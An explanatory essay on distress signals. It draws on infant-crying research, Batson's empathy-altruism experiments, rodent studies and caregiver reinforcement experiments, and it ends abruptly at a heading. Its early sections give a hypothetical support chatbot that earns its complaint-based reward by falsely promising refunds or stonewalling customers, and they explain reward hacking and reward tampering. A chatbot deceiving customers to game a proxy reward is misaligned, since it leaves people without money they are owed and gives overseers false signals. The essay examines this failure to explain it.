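# When rewarding the relief of distress teaches an agent to silence distress signals

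## Distress signals and the needs behind them

A distress signal is an expression, such as a cry, a complaint or an error report, that normally indicates an unmet need or a fault. Whoever receives one usually has a reason to want it to stop, which can lead them to help or merely to quiet the sender. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly in the parents of crying infants. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face a version of it in systems that learn from scores, because such a system can often earn a better score when complaints fall, whether or not anyone is better off.

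A father might feed his six-week-old daughter, change her nappy, check her for a fever and carry her around the flat for an hour, only to find that she is still crying. He wants the crying to stop, partly for her sake and partly for his own. A telephone company might score its support chatbot on how few complaints follow its chats. If a customer writes in because the company has charged her twice for the same month, the chatbot can probably prevent a complaint by refunding the money. It may also prevent one, and earn the same score, by falsely telling her that a refund is on its way or by sending her round in circles until she gives up.

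### Three ways to be rid of a signal

The need is the condition that the signal is about, such as a baby's hunger or a customer's missing money. Signals are useful because they usually accompany needs, but either can occur without the other. A customer who never notices a double charge has a need but sends no signal. A baby can cry for an hour when nobody, including a paediatrician, can find anything wrong.

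An agent (a person or system that acts) can stop receiving a distress signal in three ways. It can meet the need, as when a hungry baby gets milk and stops crying because the hunger has gone. It can silence the signal, ending or blocking it while the need stays unmet. A sedative does this to a hungry baby, and a complaint form that nobody can find does it to a customer. Or the agent can get out of earshot, as when a father shuts the door and goes into the garden, or a company stops reading its complaints inbox. This last response is not unusual. *Differential Effects of Infant Vocalizations on Approach-Avoidance Postural Movements in Mothers* starts from the observation that people may move away from emotional stimuli as well as towards them. Unlike silencing, moving away lets the signal continue, so somebody else may still hear it.

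The same act can meet a need or only silence the signal, depending on what the need is. Giving a crying baby a dummy meets the need if the baby wants to suck, but if the baby wants milk, it only stops the crying for a while. An observer therefore has to know the need to tell helping from silencing, and the signal is often a poor guide to it.

Researchers disagree about how much a cry reveals about the need behind it. Carollo, Montefalcone and colleagues (2023), in *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness*, hold that distinct patterns of pitch and duration correspond to distinct needs, and that experienced adults can recognise them. Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023), in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, tested a similar idea on 39,201 cries that they recorded in the homes of 24 babies. They sorted the cries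 into hunger, isolation and discomfort, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. A machine-learning classifier was right 36% of the time, and adults who had practised on the same baby's cries, with feedback after every answer, were right 35% of the time.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the review's example is the contrast between pain and hunger, and the recordings contained too few pain cries to test it. A listener can probably tell how distressed a baby is, but can much less easily tell why. The experiment also used short single cries, while a parent at home hears the whole bout of crying and knows when the baby last fed.

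The same study had to infer the need behind each cry, because newborns can't say why they are crying. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues labelled each cry mainly by the action that stopped it. This agreed with the parents' opinion of the cause in 75% of cases, and the researchers went with the action when the two differed. The rule is sensible and probably the best available, but if a cuddle happened to quiet a hungry baby, the researchers would label the cry as loneliness.

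### Why distress signals are unpleasant

A signal brings its sender little help if the receiver can comfortably ignore it. *The GIVE Database* (Mauchand, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that adults hear cries as more arousing, aversive and distracting than laughter or speech-like sounds. The paper also distinguishes a listener's judgement of what state an infant seems to be in from their judgement of how strongly the infant's voice attracts or repels them. An adult could change how the sound affects them without changing anything for the baby.

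Part of the unpleasantness has a known acoustic basis. When an animal forces a lot of air through tight vocal folds, the folds stop vibrating regularly and the sound's loudness flutters very fast. Arnal and Gonçalves (2025), in *Rough is salient*, call this quality roughness and place it between about 30 and 150 flutters a second. In their experiments, listeners disliked trains of clicks most at about 40 a second. Above roughly 130, the ear fuses the flutter into a steady pitch and the extra unpleasantness disappears. Rough sounds are also easier to locate, easier to detect when faint, and very hard to get used to. Ordinary speech and singing contain little roughness, while sirens, fire alarms and medical alerts contain a lot, apparently because their designers arrived at the same solution by trial and error.

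Arnal and Gonçalves argue that natural selection favoured roughness because of its effect on listeners, and that it is unlikely to be just a by-product of shouting. Their review is mainly about screams, which they consider more urgent than cries. But infants' cries are also rough, and they get rougher as distress rises. For example, a baby's cries are rougher during a vaccination than during a bath.

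Managers give complaints to a company a force similar to that of a distressing sound by attaching unwelcome consequences to them. A complaint lowers a score, delays a bonus, or requires somebody to write a reply. These consequences give the person who receives the complaint a reason to make it stop, which they can do with or without fixing the problem behind it.

### What infant crying signals

In *The signal functions of early infant crying*, the psychologist Joseph Soltis (2005) reviews evolutionary explanations of crying and takes cries to be largely adaptations that keep caregivers close and draw care. Infants have always faced some uncertainty about their parents, whose behaviour across human societies ranges from indulgent care to infanticide. Soltis finds no strong evidence for separate types of cry and thinks that crying may work as a graded signal. Pain, for example, raises the pitch,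 and caregivers combine this with whatever else they know.

That covers ordinary crying reasonably well. Long crying by healthy, well-fed babies is harder to explain, and Soltis considers three hypotheses about it.

- **Need.** The crying is an honest signal that the infant lacks something, and more crying means a greater lack.
- **Manipulation.** The infant cries beyond its need and so extracts extra milk or attention. Most signals must still be honest, or parents would do better to ignore them all.
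- **Vigour.** The crying shows that the infant is strong and worth raising, which makes parents less likely to reduce or withdraw their care.

The vigour hypothesis treats crying as a signal of strength. Crying uses energy. Suppose that an extra hour of it harms a weak infant more than a strong one, while both would gain the same protection from being thought strong. There is then a level of crying at which the protection outweighs the harm only for strong infants. Only they will cry that much, so parents can rely on the signal. In another version of the argument, weak infants cannot cry that much at all.

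Soltis concludes that the evidence does not strongly support any of the three hypotheses (need, vigour and manipulation), but that it fits vigour best. The effect of quieting a baby depends on which hypothesis is right. If crying signals need, an adult who quiets the baby without finding the cause leaves the need unmet. If it advertises vigour, there may be no particular need to find, and a parent could search every evening without success. Manipulation has a counterpart in customer support, where some people exaggerate a grievance in the hope of a refund, and a company can always tell itself that most complainants are doing this.

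### The crying curve and inconsolable crying

Babies' crying follows a fairly regular course in the first months. The paediatrician T. Berry Brazelton published the classic description in 1962, using records that 80 mothers in Massachusetts kept for twelve weeks. Crying and fussing rose to an average of two and three-quarter hours a day at six weeks, then fell. Ronald Barr, a developmental paediatrician, later gave the pattern its standard form, in which crying increases early, peaks in the second month and declines until the fourth. Barr's 1990 paper on this "crying curve" had the largest citation burst of any work in the literature that Carollo and colleagues mapped.

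Leaflets for parents tend to show crying rising and falling too steeply with age. *Crying in the first 12 months of life* (Vermillet, Tølbøll and colleagues, 2022) pooled parents' reports from 57 studies in 17 countries. At five to six weeks, babies cried and fussed for 126 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of about an hour, so a baby who cries for three hours is not unusual. A curve that rises and then falls peaked at about four weeks, but a model that stayed flat at about 86 minutes a day until eight weeks and then declined fitted the data just as well. In both models, babies still cried and fussed for 40 to 45 minutes a day for the rest of the first year. All these figures come from parents, whose diaries match audio recordings only moderately.

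The early peak in crying probably also occurs without the cots and feeding schedules of Western childcare. In *Crying in !Kung San Infants*, Barr, Konner and colleagues studied hunter-gatherers in Botswana whose caregivers carried their babies for more than 80% of the day and answered over 92% of cries and frets within fifteen seconds. The babies cried for roughly half as long as Dutch babies in a comparable study, mostly in short frets. Their crying was still heaviest in the first three months and probably peaked then, though the samples were too small to identify the month. Care seems to affect how much babies cry more than how their crying changes with age. However, in an earlier Canadian trial, extra carrying from the age of four weeks removed the six-week peak.

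Some of this early crying, usually called inconsolable crying, continues whatever a caregiver does. Barr describes the whole phase to parents as the Period of PURPLE Crying. University of Utah Health's *Excessive Newborn Crying* (2026) explains that the U stands for "unexpected" and the R for "resists soothing". Bouts start and stop for no apparent reason and have no connection with feeding or wet nappies. Doctors traditionally diagnosed colic when a baby cried for three hours a day, on three days a week, for three weeks. AiMH UK's *Inconsolable Crying* (2023), a fact sheet for health workers, reports that critics have called those thresholds arbitrary and that doctors find an organic cause in only 5–10% of infants. It offers a developmental explanation instead, that the infant's nervous system is still acquiring the ability to calm itself.

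The baby may still need something, even if nobody can find the cause of the crying, and the small group with a real illness is the reason to have a persistently crying baby examined. But the father in the flat cannot meet a need that he cannot identify. Unless he can put up with the noise until it passes, he has only the two ways of getting rid of the signal that do not help his daughter.

In *Parental perceptions and experiences of infant crying*, Muller, Ghio and colleagues (2022) found that some parents come to accept that babies sometimes cry for unknown reasons. Others, according to Carollo and colleagues, conclude that something is wrong with the baby or with their own ability to soothe it, and in the worst cases unsoothable crying triggers violence.

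### Reinforcement, reward and proxies

In negative reinforcement, someone learns to repeat an action because something unpleasant stopped when they did it. "Negative" refers to this removal, not to punishment. A person takes a tablet, the headache goes, and next time they reach for the tablet sooner. A father whose baby stops crying when he walks up and down the stairs will do the same tomorrow. The end of the crying strengthens his habit, whether or not the baby's need was met.

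AI researchers train systems with a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The reward need not involve any feeling. The telephone company could set the chatbot's reward at minus one for every complaint. Suppose the company has overcharged twenty customers and all twenty contact the chatbot. The chatbot's reward is zero if it refunds them all and none complains, but it is also zero if the chatbot refunds nobody and persuades all twenty to drop the matter.

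The company wants satisfied customers, but they are harder to count than complaints, so it uses the number of complaints as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Almost every practical reward is a proxy, and many work well enough as long as the system cannot easily change the number without changing what it stands for. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, as the chatbot does when it talks twenty people out of complaining. In reward tampering, a more direct form, a system interferes with the process that produces the reward.

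Modern chatbots learn partly from people's judgements. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, from a very large collection of it. The model then writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. In the usual method, if answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A is

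1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers also use other sources of reward, including user ratings, judgements by other AI models and automatic tests of whether code runs.

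A rater can notice rudeness or an obvious mistake, so human feedback captures much that a count of complaints misses, but it is still a proxy. A rater who reads the chat about the double charge sees a polite apology, a promise of a refund and a customer who says thank you, but can't tell from the transcript whether the money ever reached her account.

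## Two motives for answering distress

As long as the father in the flat has nothing better to try than feeding and rocking his daughter, his wish to comfort her and his wish for quiet lead him to do the same things, and an observer couldn't tell which wish is stronger. Once he notices how quiet it is in the garden, the two wishes favor different actions, because going out there without her would give him quiet but wouldn't comfort her.

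Psychologists call the feelings behind the two wishes personal distress and empathic concern. Personal distress is an observer's own discomfort at another's suffering, and the observer wants that discomfort to end. Empathic concern is feeling for the sufferer, and it makes the observer want to improve the sufferer's welfare. The social psychologist Daniel Batson's description of empathic concern, reproduced in City Tech OpenLab's *Empathy Handout English 2400 new* (2021), includes feeling compassionate, tender and soft-hearted. A person can have both feelings at once, and most parents of a crying baby probably do.

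Suppose that helping places a burden *h* on an observer, that leaving places a burden *l*, and that either would end the observer's discomfort *d*. Someone with only personal distress compares *d* − *h* with *d* − *l*, and leaves whenever *l* is less than *h*. Because *d* cancels out, a more unpleasant cry gives this person a stronger reason to do something, but no stronger reason to help rather than leave. Empathic concern adds a value *w* for the sufferer's recovery, which only helping can bring about, so a person who has it will help whenever *w* is greater than *h* − *l*. This assumes that leaving brings complete relief, but a father who goes out to the garden may still imagine the crying.

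### Murray's models of the response to crying

In a 1979 article in *Psychological Bulletin*, the psychologist Ann Murray compared two explanations of how parents respond to crying. In the aversive stimulus model, a cry is a noxious sound, and adults look after the baby to stop the sound. In the empathy model, which Murray proposed, a cry is a biological emergency signal that arouses "sympathetic distress" in adults, which normally leads them to try to relieve the baby for the baby's sake.

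Murray had two objections to the first model. If only the unpleasantness of the sound mattered, adults would react the same way to any noise with the same acoustic features. They would also avoid crying babies more often than they do.

Brennan (1985), in *Infant Crying*, describes how Murray tested the first point. Listeners heard ten sounds that shared the physical features that make a noise annoying: four cries from newborns, four animal sounds and two artificial sounds. Pulse strength and blood volume in the listeners' fingers fell more during the cries than during the other sounds, which Murray took as a sign of stress or active coping. This is good evidence that a cry is more than an annoying noise. However, it shows only that cries arouse people, who might then want either to help the baby or to get away from it.

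As for avoidance, the 20 mothers in *Differential Effects of Infant Vocalizations on Approach-Avoidance Postural Movements in Mothers* found cries much less pleasant than laughs, but they wanted to pick up a crying baby more than a laughing one. On a scale from 0 to 1, this desire averaged 0.84 for cries and 0.58 for laughs. The study found no statistically significant difference between cries and laughs in which way the mothers leaned as they listened. But wanting to pick up a crying baby fits both of Murray's models, because picking babies up is a well-known way to stop them crying.

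Experience with babies seems to affect how people respond to crying. Obstetric nurses rated the cries as less aversive than the other sounds, while general nurses rated all the sounds about the same. In a further experiment, people with no experience of babies sympathized less with urgent cries than with a mild cry for attention. Parents sympathized as much with a hungry baby as with one that wanted attention, but less with a baby in pain. Murray concluded that exposure to infants moves people from egoism towards altruism. The comparison can't establish this, since people who find crying bearable may be more likely to go into obstetrics or to have a second child. Brennan also complains that Murray never explained how the rating scales measured aversiveness.

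The empathy model is most useful for explaining what happens when soothing fails. Sympathetic distress lasts as long as the crying does. If a mother has tried everything, or is holding back because she is afraid of spoiling the baby, the feeling may overwhelm her, and her concern may shift from the baby's distress to her own. On this view, even a good parent could begin an evening trying to relieve the baby's distress and end it trying to relieve their own, and inconsolable crying is the kind most likely to cause this change.

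In a third explanation, John Kirkland's attribution model, an adult's response depends on what they believe caused the crying. A parent who thinks a baby is crying for attention feels annoyed and does something *to* the baby to stop it, while a parent who blames teething feels sympathy and does something *for* the baby. Brennan found support for this when mothers rated their own babies' cries at home, as they happened. Their feelings depended heavily on what they thought had caused the crying, not just on how unpleasant it sounded. When the mothers heard recordings later, the sound seemed to matter more than it had at home, and they reported fewer negative feelings.

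Researchers have since tried to measure the balance between the two motives directly. PsyPost describes a study in which 259 women pregnant with their first child watched videos of crying babies and then answered questions about their thoughts and feelings. The researchers counted a woman as "infant-oriented" if, among other things, she recognised the babies' distress and felt empathy for them. According to a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2014), women who had had good childhoods, or had come to terms with bad ones, were more infant-oriented and responded more sensitively to their own babies.

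Tiredness may have the opposite effect. In *A comprehensive model of women's social cognition and responsiveness to infant crying*, Leerkes, Bailes and colleagues (2021) linked short-term sleep loss to poorer self-control, poorer self-control to more self-centred reactions to crying, and those reactions to less intention to respond. These links are correlations, and people may not act as they intend, but the findings are relevant to parents of six-week-olds, who usually sleep very little.

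### Batson's escape experiments

Parents love their babies and can't easily leave them, which makes it hard to separate the two motives, so Batson studied strangers instead. His empathy-altruism hypothesis, which he summarises in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), holds that empathic concern makes a person want the other's welfare as an ultimate goal, that is, for its own sake. The helper may also feel better afterwards, but the help isn't selfish if feeling better was a by-product and not the aim.

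Batson and his colleagues reported their first test in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first of two experiments, 44 women students each watched what they believed was live video of a student called Elaine receiving electric shocks while she worked on a task. Elaine was acting and received no shocks, but she seemed to find them very hard to bear. The experimenter asked each participant whether she would take the rest in Elaine's place.

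The researchers raised or lowered empathic concern by showing each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very like the participant's own or very different. They also varied the ease of escape. Some participants believed that if they refused to swap, they could stop watching. Others believed that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds of shocks. Each group had eleven women, and the numbers who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

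| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathic concern | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High empathic concern | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

(Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* gives these percentages but prints the 64% as 62%, which no number of women out of eleven would produce.)

Most of the women with little empathic concern helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but left when they could. Personal distress alone would produce this pattern. Being able to leave easily made no such difference to the women with high empathic concern. Leaving could have ended their own discomfort but, as In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, it would have done nothing for Elaine.

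With groups of only eleven, a gap at least as large as seven against two, in the predicted direction, would turn up by chance about 4% of the time even if ease of escape had no effect on the low-concern women. The case therefore rests on repeated experiments with the same logic. According to In-Mind, there have been more than half a dozen, and people with little empathic concern consistently helped less when escape was easy.

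Another weakness is that the questionnaire may have changed more than empathic concern. People like those who resemble them, and may feel more obliged to them. In the second 1981 experiment, the researchers avoided this by giving everyone a dummy pill. They told some participants that it caused warmth and sensitivity, so that these women would attribute their empathic concern to the pill and notice mainly their distress. They told the others that it caused uneasiness, so that they would notice mainly their empathic concern. The results again fitted the hypothesis.

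In a later study, Batson's team compared participants who felt mainly distress with participants who felt mainly empathic concern. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that the distressed participants were more likely to help when escape was difficult. Personal distress can therefore produce more help than empathic concern does, as long as people cannot easily leave.

Empathic concern has limits too. In another experiment in that series, the researchers made the shocks sound much worse. Participants who felt mainly empathic concern then tended to leave if leaving was easy, as the distressed participants had. In the terms of the earlier sum, *h* had grown too large for *w* to outweigh. A parent may reach the same point in the third hour of a baby's crying while still loving the baby.

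### Cialdini's objections and Batson's replies

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) challenged psychologists' long-standing assumption that people help others ultimately to benefit themselves. Other psychologists accepted the results but thought a subtler form of self-interest could explain them.

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, and his colleagues suggested that people help to relieve their own sadness. Feeling for Elaine makes an observer sad, and people learn as they grow up that helping lifts their mood. Walking out would end the unpleasant sight but leave the sadness, so a purely selfish person might still prefer to help. Cialdini's team tested this by giving some participants unexpected money or praise before the chance to help, and in another experiment by persuading them that a drug had temporarily stopped their mood from changing. Participants with high empathic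 concern then helped less. Batson's team replied with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a film that would cheer them up whether they helped or not. They helped just as much as the rest. Batson's is probably the cleaner test, because the prospect of a film removes the selfish reason to help without interrupting the sympathy, whereas money or praise may take a person's mind off Elaine.

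In one experiment, people with high and low empathic concern both helped less when others were likely to judge them, according to reading notes at adambrown.info. The average helping score of people with high concern was 2.44 when judgement was unlikely and 1.71 when it was likely. For people with low concern, the scores were 1.29 and 0.67. If sympathetic people helped because they would be ashamed to be seen refusing, they should have helped more when others could judge them.

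Cialdini later proposed that people feel empathic concern mostly for those with whom they feel a kind of oneness, so helping others is partly a way of helping themselves. His team asked participants to imagine a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and to rate how far their two identities overlapped. After the researchers controlled for this overlap, empathic concern no longer predicted how much help people said they would give. Batson's team objected that these were only stated intentions in imaginary situations. In their own experiments, they varied whether the person in need belonged to the participant's group, and empathic concern increased helping for outsiders as well.

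Another objection is that leaving may not have been an easy escape for sympathetic participants, who might keep thinking about Elaine all evening. Eric Stocks and his colleagues addressed this in 2009 by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget about the person in need. Empathic concern still increased helping.

Batson has the stronger case in most of these exchanges, although psychologists have not settled whether altruism is ever pure. That question matters less than it seems to for the choice between meeting a need and silencing a signal, because some motives that are selfish in Batson's sense still give a person reason to attend to the need, while others don't. If the father looks after his daughter because he feels that they are one, he still has a reason to find out what is wrong with her, and turning down the volume won't help him do that. If he only wants to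 stop feeling sad, a funny film would work as well as helping her.

### Rats that end distress, and rats that end noise

Rats can't report their motives, so an experimenter has to infer them from what the rats will work for. In 1962, Rice and Gainer hung a rat in a harness just above the floor of a cage, where it squealed and wriggled. A second rat could lower it to the floor by pressing a bar. Rats pressed the bar much more for a hanging rat than for a hanging block of polystyrene foam. Rice and Gainer put the word "altruism" in quotation marks in their paper's title, *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat*.

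A year later, Lavery and Foley published a reply, *Altruism or Arousal in the Rat?* They removed the hanging rat and kept only the noise. Their rats could press a bar to switch off either recorded squeals or white noise, a steady hiss, and they pressed it to stop both. Since the hiss didn't come from an animal in need, sympathy can't explain why the rats switched it off.

This removes the main reason for calling the first result altruism, but it does not show that rats are indifferent to one another, since a rat could dislike loud noise and also care about a companion. The first experiment could not separate these motives because pressing the bar both lowered the suspended rat and ended its squealing. To separate them, an experimenter would have to offer two bars, one that lowered the rat while a recording of its squeals kept playing, and one that cut off the sound but left the rat hanging.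 A rat that wanted only quiet would learn to press the second.

### Care, avoidance and attack in rodents

Even if distress calls always bothered adult animals, that alone would not determine how they responded. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews research on the brain circuits of parenting, mostly in mice and rats. The same circuits can produce care, neglect or attack, sometimes in the same individual.

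Among mice that have never mated, females often look after a strange pup, while males typically attack it. The attacks depend partly on chemical signals that a mouse detects on contact, with an organ in its nose. When researchers disabled this organ, these males stopped attacking pups and began caring for them. Males also groomed pups when researchers weakly stimulated one group of neurons in the amygdala, a region that helps to give sights and smells their emotional meaning, but stronger stimulation of the same neurons could make them kill pups.

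Repeated contact with pups turns many indifferent or hostile adult animals into reliable carers, even females without ovarian hormones. The change weakens brain pathways that carry aversion to pups and recruits others that carry reward.

An animal's internal state can also affect how it treats pups. Hungry virgin female mice may neglect or attack pups because the neurons that drive hunger inhibit the medial preoptic area, a brain region central to parental care. The likelihood depends on the female's hormonal cycle, and hunger does not make females attack if they are already used to pups. Virgin female rats stopped retrieving and grooming pups when researchers infused a stress hormone into their brains, and at higher doses they killed the pups. Earlier experience with pups prevented the killing.

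In mice, one group of neurons in the medial preoptic area promotes care, and another group nearby promotes attack. Each inhibits the other, so greater activity in one tends to shut the other down. Jamieson and Kohl regard this as a switch that reproductive state biases toward care or attack. We can't assume the details hold in people, but the switch makes it easier to see how a tired and frightened parent might go from rocking a baby to wanting to throw it without first becoming indifferent.

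The same research suggests that unpleasantness is part of normal care. In female mice, pups' distress calls activate neurons in the lateral habenula, a small brain region that signals unpleasant events, and these neurons are also active while the female fetches the pup back to the nest. First-time mothers became worse at retrieving pups and building nests when researchers damaged the region or switched it off for long periods. A mother with no aversion to distress calls might therefore care for her pups less well.

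Pups also attract adults when there is no distress to end. Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups, in some tests more often than for cocaine. Relief from crying can't explain this, but it isn't evidence of concern either, since an animal may enjoy the company of pups without caring how they are. Mother mice under threat face a choice closer to the one Batson gave his students. They could flee and leave both the danger and the pup behind, but they prefer to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety.

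### What an aversion to distress can explain

An aversion to distress signals is enough to explain helping when helping is the easiest way to stop the signal. That explains why the low-concern women took shocks when they would otherwise have had to watch, and perhaps why Rice and Gainer's rats helped. It probably explains much ordinary childcare too, since a hungry baby in a small flat is hard to escape and milk stops the crying faster than anything else. The aversion can also motivate a parent to learn that milk works.

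The wish to escape distress signals cannot explain why ten of eleven women took the shocks when they were free to leave. It also cannot explain why parents give care when there is no signal, such as waking a sleepy newborn for a feed or checking the breathing of a baby who has gone unusually quiet. Someone who only wanted to avoid crying would leave a silent baby alone. Such acts need a second motive that depends on how the baby is, not on how much noise it makes. The same holds for machines, so an AI with something like a mother's instincts, as Geoffrey Hinton suggests, would need this second motive too.

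Batson's participants could leave, but he did not offer them a way to silence Elaine. Suppose a button had made her look calm on the screen while the shocks continued, and the participants knew this. His reasoning implies that those who felt only personal distress would press it, as long as that was easier for them than taking the shocks themselves, and that those who felt enough empathic concern would not.

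If participants did not know the shocks were continuing, their concern might not protect Elaine. A sympathetic participant who saw her relax would probably think the shocks had stopped and go home pleased. Similarly, a loving father who gives his daughter a medicine that happens to sedate her may think she is quiet because she is comfortable. He would want to know if he was wrong, but her silence gives him no reason to check.

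## How a caregiver learns to repeat whatever stops the crying

A father whose daughter goes quiet after he gives her a sedating medicine will probably give it sooner the next night. This is negative reinforcement, and it can happen without him intending or even noticing it.

The learning runs in a loop, from a cry to an act to quiet, and then to a greater chance of the same act at the next cry. Psychologists have described this kind of learning with simple formulas since the 1950s. If *p* is the chance that he will try a particular act when she cries, and quiet follows the act, then

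new *p* = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast he learns. If the crying continues, *p* falls to *p* − *ap* instead. Suppose he starts with a 10% chance of trying the medicine, and *a* is 0.2. One success raises the chance to 28%, a second to 42% and a third to 54%. The formula has no term for what the baby needed. Milk that ended her hunger would raise *p* by exactly as much as a sedative that left her hungry.

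A caregiver can also learn to repeat an act that didn't stop the crying. Bouts of inconsolable crying end for no apparent reason, and a parent trying one remedy after another stops when the crying does, so the last remedy always seems to have worked. If a father tries rocking, singing and a warm bath, and the crying happens to end while he is running the vacuum cleaner, he will probably start with the vacuum cleaner the next day. That habit should fade after a few evenings when the vacuum cleaner doesn't help. Acts that really do silence a baby are more worrying because they will keep working, which gives the caregiver a reason to keep repeating them.

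### Students, dolls and a recorded cry

Researchers can hardly arrange for a real baby to cry until an adult finds the right response, so they have mostly used dolls. *The role of negative reinforcement in infant caregiving* (Thompson, Bruzek and Cotnoir-Bichelman, 2011) describes 11 undergraduates who each looked after a doll while a recording of an infant's cry played. The researchers chose one form of care, such as rocking, as the one that would stop the cry and could also keep it from starting. The cry came to control what nine of the 11 students did. They learned what ended the noise rather than what was good for the doll, since a doll has no needs, though some may also have wanted to do well in an experiment.

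Nine students then went through a phase in which nothing they did stopped the cry. Psychologists call this extinction, because a learned response usually dies out once it is no longer rewarded. Seven of the nine gave up the response that had worked before. The other two kept using it until the researchers reinforced a different form of care.

*Negative Reinforcement in Infant Care Simulation* (Tye, 2014) repeated the experiment with three participants and a computerised doll that could detect shaking, rough handling and an unsupported head. When nothing the participants did would stop the cry, two of them stopped feeding the doll, which had earlier quieted it, and the third fed it less. They kept rocking it about as much as before, and nobody handled it roughly.

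Giving up makes sense with a doll, but it shows that this kind of learning can discourage good care that doesn't reduce crying, as well as reinforce bad care that does. A baby with an earache may get some comfort from her father's arms and cry anyway. If he learns only from whether she stops crying, he will learn that holding her is useless.

When a response stops ending the crying, a caregiver may return to an older one that used to work. Psychologists call this resurgence. In *Resurgence of infant caregiving responses* (Bruzek, Thompson and Peters, 2009), adults in a similar simulation learned ways of ending a recorded cry. When these stopped working, the adults went back to ways that had worked earlier. An old habit can thus survive long disuse, which matters if the habit was harmful. A father who gave up the medicine months ago because rocking had begun to work might go back to the medicine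 on the first night that rocking fails.

These experiments are tiny, but that matters less than it would in a survey because each participant serves as their own comparison. The researchers change the rule about what stops the cry and see whether the person's behaviour changes with it. Nine clear cases out of 11 are good evidence that relief from crying can control what an adult does, but weak evidence of how many parents it controls, or how strongly, when the baby is their own.

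### Parents whose soothing worked or failed

Chen, Barr and colleagues (2019), in *When soothing succeeds*, ran a larger test with 60 couples, all first-time parents. Each parent looked after a programmable doll alone. Most did this at home, when their own babies were two to four months old. The doll cried for six minutes, and the parent could soothe it at first, but after a while nobody could. The parent then chose one of three soothing techniques, and the researchers had decided at random whether it would work. After a second trial of the same kind, they looked at whether the parent chose the same technique again.

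Of the 59 parents whose first choice had failed, 47 (80%) switched to another technique, compared with 32 of the 61 (52%) whose first choice had worked. Choosing at random among the three techniques each time would produce a switch 67% of the time, so success seems to have made parents more likely to repeat a technique, and failure more likely to abandon it. Because the researchers assigned success at random, the difference can't be due to more skilful parents choosing better techniques.

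The researchers wanted to know why some people shake babies repeatedly, but parents in the experiment could choose only among three ordinary ways of soothing a baby. The result supports part of the explanation, that parents tend to repeat what has just worked, but doesn't show whether they would repeat something violent. The effect was also modest. More than half of the parents who had succeeded still tried something different the next time, perhaps because one success taught them little, or because they were curious about the other techniques and knew they were holding a doll.

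Failed soothing also frustrated parents, and mothers reported more frustration than fathers. In a conference abstract, Davila, Cote and colleagues (2018) reported on 151 parents who looked after a simulated infant through prolonged crying. As the crying went on, the parents' care became less warm and more intrusive, insensitive and inconsistent. So a parent facing inconsolable crying is likely to try new things and to do them less gently, and is most likely to repeat whatever they were doing when the crying ended.

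### From rocking to shaking

Few people would choose to shake a baby hard, but a parent might gradually learn that it stops the crying, starting with the rocking and bouncing that almost every parent does. Witts and Bruzek (2022), in *An Analogue Assessment of Caregiver Escape from Infant Crying*, suggest that a baby may get used to a given amount of movement, so that a parent has to move it a little more vigorously to get the same break from crying. Each increase that brings quiet then becomes the parent's usual level. Animal trainers use the same process, called shaping, when they reward small steps towards a trick that the animal would never have performed at the outset. Here, the baby's growing tolerance would increase the movement required without any trainer. Witts and Bruzek think the process could take weeks or months.

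They tested a small part of this idea on seven students, six women and one man, using a doll with a motion sensor inside. The sensor counted a "shake" each time the movement changed direction, whether the student was rocking the doll, bouncing it or slapping its back. One back-and-forth movement therefore counted as two shakes, and the lowest target, one to two shakes a second, was about the pace of ordinary rocking. The cry stopped when the student's average rate fell within the target range, or after two minutes if it never did. A student met the standard for a range by hitting the target within ten seconds on three cries in a row. After the student had met the standard one or more times, the target rose to two to four shakes a second, then to four to seven.

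All seven students met the standard for the lowest range, although one did so only near the end of the two-hour session. Two met it for the middle range, and others were getting faster when their time ran out. Nobody met it for the highest range, although one student came close, ending three successive cries in 10, 7 and 15 seconds, but was slower on the second attempt. Relief from crying thus controlled how fast the students moved the doll only at low and moderate rates.

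The result is still informative because earlier experiments had shown only that the end of a cry could reinforce one kind of care over another, such as rocking over feeding. In this experiment, it changed the speed of a single action, as the shaping hypothesis requires. But the hypothesis is about danger, and the sensor measured speed, not force, so a quick, shallow jiggle could count as a high rate. The experiment also didn't reach the most worrying range.

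The students' failure at the highest rate is also hard to interpret. It may show that people resist treating even a doll roughly, or only that two hours is too short. A student could get relief by simply waiting, too, since the cry always stopped after two minutes. One student put the doll in its cot and went to sit in the rocking chair. Another laid it on the floor and told it stories. Five of the seven mentioned frustration afterwards, which is some evidence that they took the task seriously, though each was also earning $100, far more than Witts and Bruzek would have chosen to pay. (They had advertised the sum by mistake.)

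Witts and Bruzek also suggest why a parent might learn to shake a baby rather than hit it with an object. A parent who is already holding the baby can shake it at once, whereas fetching an object takes time in which the parent might do something else. By the same reasoning, much good care is harder to learn because it takes longer to stop the crying. Finding out that a formula disagrees with a baby can take days, and quiet that comes so late does little to reinforce the habit of investigating.

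### What people who shook babies told investigators

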